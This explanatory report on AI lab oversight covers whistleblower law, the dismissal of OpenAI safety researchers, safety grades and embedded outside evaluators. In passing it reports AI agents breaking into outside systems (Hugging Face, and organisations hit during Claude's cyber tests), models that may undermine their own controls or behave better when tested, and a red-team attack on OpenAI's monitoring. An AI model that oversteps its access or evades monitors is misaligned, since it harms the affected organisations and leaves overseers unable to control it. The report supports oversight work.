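Contractors generally have no protection under SB 53, although labs often hire them to attack models and look for dangerous behaviour. A contractor who works full time for one lab might persuade a court that she is an employee. Outside evaluators get no protection from retaliation either, so a lab could end a testing contract because the testers spoke to the state. Employees whose contracts fall under another jurisdiction's law, such as many of Google DeepMind's staff in London, must rely on that law instead.

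Even when the act protects an employee, the penalty for retaliating against them is low. The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for a missing safety report. LawAI doubts that the retaliation fine would deter a company with more than $500 million in revenue, though a successful lawsuit could cost the company more.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect AI workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or to public health or safety. The danger would not have to threaten a minimum number of deaths. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed a similar text, which also covers contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues consider Grassley's bill the strongest proposal, partly because it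 would stop employers from forcing retaliation disputes into private arbitration. Congress does not appear to have enacted either version by early December.

### Grades for whistleblowing policies

A company can promise its staff more than the law requires. The *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, scored companies' whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on each of 29 items. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0.

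The top three scores are too close to rank the companies with confidence. A gap of 0.3 amounts to fewer than nine points out of 290, so one company could overtake another by documenting a single item better.

Missing information counted as zero, so a company with no rule against retaliation scored the same on that point as one that kept its rule private. Employees deciding whether to speak up can read a private policy, but outsiders can't tell whether it exists. xAI did not answer the 2026 survey, so its score rests on an earlier one. SaferAI gave xAI's promises to staff 75%, which contradicts this score less than it seems to, because a short promise of anonymity and protection can be clear and still leave most of 29 questions unanswered. xAI deleted that promise from its framework about four weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence.

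A company with a good policy can still treat employees who raise concerns badly. The institute found Meta's policy reasonable but criticised the company for actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. OpenAI received its score of 5.4 three months before it dismissed the three researchers who wrote to its safety committee.

### Devin Kim's case against xAI and SpaceX

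Devin Kim joined xAI in 2024 and rose to a leading position within months. On 9 June 2026 he sued xAI and SpaceX in a California court, three days before SpaceX listed its shares. He alleges that Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who supervised him, rejected his attempts to put guardrails on Grok and dismissed him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to company leaders on AI safety. Kim also claims that Ba ignored Musk's instructions to test the model properly, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal.

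Kim repeated some of his allegations to the New York City Council in October. According to *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026), he testified that he had warned that Grok could help people make bombs and biological weapons, and that his boss had called safety work useless because AI would kill everyone anyway. A SpaceX government relations manager told the council that she didn't know about his dismissal. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, said afterwards that she did not believe the manager. The manager may have had no part in the dismissal, which happened before SpaceX bought xAI, but the lawsuit had been public for four months.

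None of Kim's allegations has been proved. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond when he sued, and no detailed defence or ruling on the merits appears to have become public by early December. Kim now runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that campaigns on these risks. His job gives him an interest in drawing attention to them, but it also fits his claim that he cared about them at xAI.

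If Kim's account is right, it shows why employees need a way to report concerns without going through the person in charge. Ba led both safety and research at xAI, so the executive who should have received Kim's warning was the one who allegedly rejected it. SB 53 requires large developers to offer an anonymous reporting channel, but it took effect more than three months after Kim's dismissal. He is suing for retaliation and wrongful discharge under other California law. The older whistleblower law protects reports of illegality rather than danger, which may explain why his complaint stresses that xAI's neglect "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts.

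The case may also test how far a buyer is liable for a lab's earlier treatment of its staff. SpaceX did not own xAI in September 2025. A parent company is not normally liable just because it owns a subsidiary, so Kim may have to show that SpaceX took on xAI's liabilities or that the two companies operated as one. Musk's control of both could help Kim with the second argument, though it would probably not be enough on its own. Even if a court removed SpaceX from the case, Kim could still win damages from xAI, and SpaceX would bear the loss as its owner. A buyer therefore has a financial reason to ask, before it signs, whether the lab has dismissed anyone who complained about safety. But Kim sued four months after the merger, so SpaceX could have known about his complaint beforehand only if xAI or Kim had told it.

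### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, and that the third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the outside group that OpenAI had asked to examine the break-in.

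OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. It also described a pattern of misconduct. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI said that each had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. A research leader told staff in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

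The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that the only reason he was given was how he had communicated with METR. He says he received no details and nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. He called the dismissals pretextual.

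Wang's case concerned her access to an executive's email. She says the company gave her the access for recruiting and the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. Korbak and colleagues write in their joint letter that she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. They also deny being the source of a September article in The Information about Astra's design, and say the article undermined their work. They were trying to keep models monitorable, meaning that people can check what a model intends by reading its written reasoning. Balesni was seeking commitments on this from several companies, and says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

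OpenAI has not published the evidence that would settle the dispute. It may have good reasons, such as protecting the privacy of former staff or the secrets it says they mishandled. A lab whose models can break into well-defended networks has to control who learns how it trains and guards them, and those controls have to cover safety researchers too. But when a company explains dismissals only orally, the people dismissed can't respond properly, and their colleagues can't learn what to avoid. METR, which might know whether it received anything improper, declined to comment.

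Korbak and colleagues say in the letter that internal policies for the investigation "were being developed in real time". This claim helps both sides. If it is true, Korbak could easily have broken a rule by honest mistake, but it is also harder for OpenAI to maintain that all of its policies were clear.

Whether SB 53 protects a disclosure depends mainly on who receives it. If Korbak told a manager that Astra's reasoning was becoming dangerously hard to check, the law might protect him, provided he reasonably believed the danger was catastrophic. It would not protect him for telling METR the same thing, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI. This rule works poorly for someone whose employer has assigned him to talk to an outside group. He isn't blowing the whistle in the usual sense, so he depends on the company's permission, and the company can later dispute what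 it had permitted.

A court could still examine OpenAI's motive. If any of the three sued and showed that an internal safety warning had contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed that person anyway. A documented breach of policy might be enough to prove this. None of the three appears to have sued.

In an earlier dispute of this kind, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objection and gave another reason, which she denies. Two disputed cases can discourage employees from raising concerns even though they don't establish a habit of retaliation, because employees have to judge the risk without knowing which side is right.

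Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to clarify how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluators. On 12 September, Sam Altman had promised independent evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. If OpenAI keeps that promise, evaluators could look up many records themselves, and the next person in Korbak's job would less often have to decide what to send them.

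### Whether to resign or stay

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked on the early stages of model training, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He wrote that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). His post received more than 115 million views within two days. According to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), the post brought three senators with very different views on AI together behind one bill.

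Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still holds shares in OpenAI, but he criticised OpenAI just as strongly. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, but feared that it would: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." His main complaint was about an industry race that is legal and public, so SB 53's reporting channels would have been of little use to him.

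Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". It counts in Anthropic's favour that a senior employee could say this in public without immediately losing his job. But Anthropic's policy gives the decision to stop a model to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, not to him.

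Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, took the opposite view in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, published on 8 October, the day the three dismissed researchers released their letter. Leaving deprives a lab of scarce skills and of the reassurance that careful people work there. Someone who has left can also criticise the company without fear of dismissal, though confidentiality terms usually still apply. But the lab loses a sceptical tester for its next model, and if the most worried staff leave first, testing will fall to those who worry least. The person who left also soon knows less about what is happening inside the company.

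Staff have more influence when they act together, because managers can't dismiss hundreds of people as easily as a few. OpenAI's employees used that influence in 2023 to restore Altman as chief executive, but employees could in principle also use it to stop a release. In July 2026, 394 OpenAI employees were among more than a thousand lab staff who signed the open letter on slowing frontier development.

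In November, the Axios article *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. Six days later, Dario Amodei announced Anthropic's six-week pause. Pressure from staff who had stayed may have contributed, but Anthropic also faced outside criticism and had its own test results to consider.

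SB 53 gives the anonymous reporting channel to covered employees, so a tester who intends to resign over a specific danger in a model needs to file her report before she leaves if she wants to use it. The company then has to investigate the report and present it to its directors within the quarter, even if she has left by then.

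## Outside evaluators and public ratings

An internal tester who files a report before resigning has to rely on the lab to investigate it. External evaluators don't work for the lab, so a new head of safety can't dismiss them or move them to another team. But they still depend on the lab, because it decides which models, records and staff they can have access to.

### Four kinds of outside check

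| Check | What outsiders see | Who pays | What they may publish | What they can do if they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | A nearly finished model, often for a short time | Donors, governments or the lab | Depends on the agreement; the lab often summarises the results itself | Warn the lab, or publish if allowed |
| Review of a risk report | The company's written argument, sometimes with unpublished evidence | Donors, in the case of the nonprofit METR | A review, which the lab may be able to redact | Publish the disagreement and press for a revision |
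| Evaluators inside the lab | Staff, internal tools and training records, within agreed limits | Depends on the evaluator | Findings, usually after redactions | Raise it with managers, then publish |
| Public grading | Public documents and answers to a survey | The publisher | Everything | Give a low grade |

None of these arrangements lets an outsider stop a release.

The UK AI Security Institute ran short of time when testing GPT-6 Astra before launch. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, a lab that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues that testing the final model is not enough. Apollo notes that the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on a lab's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. A model that recognises a test may also behave better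 in it than in real use.

Apollo wanted to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in this conclusion. But the incident supports its argument, because the first signs were in OpenAI's internal records in May, and someone testing a finished model would never have seen those records.

Evaluators can depend on labs without taking their money. METR raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, but it also needs access to models. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, but not xAI, as companies that have provided access and tokens, the units in which labs measure use of their models. METR's research would be harder if a lab withdrew this help.

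### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Its reasons were that the models probably lacked strong hidden capabilities, that undetected severe misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from milder misalignment.

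Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

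This is weaker support for Anthropic than the word "agree" suggests. If a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to do much damage, a more capable successor loses that protection and may not be safe, though good safeguards might carry over to it.

The reviewers read the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since describing what monitors miss could help someone evade them. But people who read only the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much.

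Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed some wording after its comments but did not change their conclusions. They describe the review as relatively lightweight because it used only the internal report. The review came out on 20 October, five days after Anthropic announced closer access for METR, but the reviewers had started work under the old terms.

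In an earlier dispute, METR (2026) found in May that the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February report did not support its conclusion. METR then published an updated review that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make in the public version, and promised another review if the final text differed significantly. METR had therefore persuaded Anthropic to improve its argument, but the model, Claude Opus 4.6, was already on sale.

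### What the labs promised in September 2026

In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training as well as finished models. Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same.

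Some accounts call the promised access permanent. "Ongoing" is a little weaker, because it sets no end date but doesn't rule one out.

The leaders of two other labs responded with statements that did not commit their labs to anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details still needed work.

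| Lab | Response in September | Carried out by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Committed to ongoing, employee-like access | Six METR staff working inside the company; first high-access assessment published |
| OpenAI | Promised the same | Agreements for temporary pilots with four organisations, with limits on access |
| Google DeepMind | Supported the direction | No embedded team announced |
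| xAI | Musk agreed with Amodei | No embedded team announced |

Google had at least taken part in an earlier assessment by METR. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start operating without permission. xAI did not take part.

### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had started receiving access. Anthropic also named SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and wrote that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. Six METR employees received company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

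Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the new terms removed Anthropic's veto over publication. The company can still require redactions.

Before the pledge, working with METR had already led Anthropic to discover an incident it had missed. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. While collecting transcripts for METR in August, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed, containing a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or worse severity, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic might have overlooked the fourth incident for longer if it hadn't been preparing records for an outsider.

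METR published the results of its first high-access assessment on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR can publish that opinion, but Anthropic still decides whether a model has crossed the threshold.

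METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, Anthropic said, it could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose whether they depended on redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

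These rights stop a lab from passing off a censored report as complete, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement. That takes a lot of trust in this case, because METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) considers this a problem for the whole field. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, whereas an accountant can check a company's books against settled rules. If evaluators' reasoning stays secret, other researchers can't find its mistakes or develop better standards. Anthropic's concern about helping competitors is reasonable, particularly if faster competitors would make the race more dangerous. But the same concern could justify hiding almost any detail about how AI speeds up research, the subject METR was there to assess.

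Gyges had argued in September that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Weaker ties might disqualify a financial auditor. METR's criticisms in October and November are evidence that these ties did not silence it, though they can't show whether a more distant evaluator would have been harsher. Gyges also objected that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it had, and the end of the veto doesn't address either objection.

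### OpenAI's narrower pilots

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as partners. The company also set out protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing findings.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's plan to have six people work within OpenAI for four months. They would investigate whether models in training, tests and internal use try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. Transluce agreed to spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

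NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the pilot gave much more restricted access than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but agreed that the programme did not meet Altman's promise. He noticed that OpenAI did not mention that promise and instead presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord is easier to satisfy, since a lab can work with an evaluator without giving it anything like an employee's access.

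Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo complained that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. The limits could prevent Apollo from determining whether OpenAI's models might act against users or whether safeguards would detect this, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had negotiated the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, a practice it calls "meta-transparency". If Apollo had lacked that right, readers might have taken an inconclusive result next spring as reassurance.

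OpenAI has some reason to be careful about whom it admits. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys earlier in the year, although the key was for public models and METR believes no sensitive information was accessed. A short pilot also lets both sides find out what access is useful. According to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, finished a three-week attack on OpenAI's internal monitoring in October, before the pilots began, and found several new weaknesses. So a small team with a narrow task can find real problems, but it can't check whether a lab keeps all its commitments.

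### Would the access survive a new leader or owner?

The pilots are temporary, so a successor to Altman could let them expire. Altman's promise would still be on record, but nobody appears to have a legal right to enforce it.

Anthropic has not announced an end date for METR's access. If a contract guarantees that access, it would normally still bind the company after a change of chief executive or a sale of shares. New leaders could end the access only as the contract allowed, but its terms are not public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust's power to request an outside review is better protected against a new chief executive, because Anthropic's board has to approve changes to the policy that contains it. A buyer who could replace the board could still remove that power.

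A transition can also make access less useful even if the agreement stays the same. Evaluators need lab staff who know which records exist and what they mean. When OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, METR lost its technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, regardless of whether the dismissal was justified. A licence-and-hire deal could cause a bigger problem, because evaluators might keep their access to the old lab while its researchers built new models at a company that had never agreed to admit evaluators.

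State law would fill only part of the gap. California requires a large developer to describe how it uses outside assessors, so a new owner could use fewer of them and still comply by publishing the change. The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 will continue if the lab changes owners, but they check compliance and won't place evaluators inside the lab.

### The AI Safety Index

Outside groups can grade labs publicly without being invited, so a new owner can't stop them. For its July 2026 *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including tests for dangerous capabilities and company governance. It collected public evidence and survey answers until 3 June. Seven experts then graded the companies in each area, choosing how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

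| Company | Previous grade, winter 2025 | July 2026 grade | Score out of 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. The Future of Life Institute reported "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" there, and no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about release. It recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it could not tell which internal body could halt a release independently of the executives.

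Small differences in the grades mean little. On the usual American scale, a D- starts at 0.7, so xAI failed by 0.05 points and OpenAI missed another C+ by 0.02. Individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

The index kept 35 indicators from its previous edition, so comparing editions gives a rough measure of how a lab changed during a transition. xAI merged with SpaceX between the two editions and its grade dropped, but the merger may not have caused the drop. The two new indicators, major safety incidents and military use, both count towards current harms, where xAI received an F. xAI's image scandal, which began before the merger, also occurred between the two editions.

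Reliance on public information is a more serious limit. xAI did not return the survey, which included questions about safety teams, so "no evidence" could mean that it had no such team or that it had not disclosed one. The Washington Post's count of two or three people for most of 2025 makes the first explanation more likely. Relying on public information can also make a company look better than it is. Anthropic came first partly because of its transparency, yet METR thought less of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing what the company had withheld.

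The index was also partly out of date when it appeared. The reviewers graded xAI before it replaced its December 2025 framework on 30 June and before SpaceXAI published its fuller card for Grok 4.6. OpenAI led the index on risk assessment, but evidence collection ended before the company understood that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

The institute campaigns on the risks it grades, and this affects some of its criteria. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. A company might be just as careful as those that signed but refuse because it disagrees with the policy. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which in May signed a letter warning investors about xAI. The panel also includes established academics such as Stuart Russell of the University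 of California, Berkeley, and the institute publishes much of its evidence, so readers can check many of the judgements. The specific findings, such as those on whistleblowing policies, are more useful than the letter grades.

### A supervisor with the power to stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose adding independent funding and stop authority, which embedded evaluators lack. All participating labs would pay into a common fund managed by an independent body, so that no lab paid its own supervisors. A supervisor with a concern would take it to a named senior person, then to the board and then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step.

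If that failed, the supervisor could halt actions on a short published list:

- starting a training run above a set amount of computing power
- releasing a model above a set level of capability
- letting AI agents work outside a closed test environment

The person with this power would not report to the chief executive, and the lab could not dismiss them. An emergency stop would be short unless the independent body extended it, and the lab would have the right to a fast appeal. The supervisor would also have to record decisions not to act. The paper gives the example of Switzerland's financial regulator, which had concerns about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

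Such a supervisor might not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI never decided to let those agents out, so the supervisor would have had to notice the traffic that the company's own staff misjudged. Employee-level access would have made that possible but far from certain.

The lack of agreed measurements is a harder problem. A bank supervisor can order a bank to raise capital because both sides can calculate how much it has. If Cotra is right about the state of the science, a supervisor at an AI lab would often have to halt the lab's work based on a disputed judgement. Mistakes would be expensive and appeals common. But a chief executive who approves a release relies on the same uncertain evidence and has more to gain from going ahead.

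The paper proposes that labs start with a contract, as New York's banks did before the United States had a central bank. Those banks examined one another through a clearing house that could suspend or expel a member. The stops would take effect only after a set number of labs had signed, so that early signers would not fall behind the rest. The independent body does not yet exist, and no lab appears to have agreed to such a contract. Three of the paper's four authors work on tools for reviewing such decisions, which gives them a stake in the idea.

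Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that a contract is least binding when it is most needed. A lab facing a stop on years of work could withdraw, restructure or move the work to a country where the contract can't be enforced. If xAI had signed such a contract in 2025, SpaceX could, after the merger, have trained the next Grok in a subsidiary that had never signed. The supervisor would have kept full authority over xAI, but xAI would have had no work left to stop.

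A better contract would also cover the lab's parent, its other subsidiaries and any buyer, and set out what happens if the lab withdraws. The paper suggests that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers could refuse to deal with an unsupervised lab. This would put more pressure on a lab that rents its computers than on SpaceX, which has its own data centres. The authors accept that a contract will not keep an unwilling lab under supervision, and that lasting supervision will need a law with licences and sanctions.
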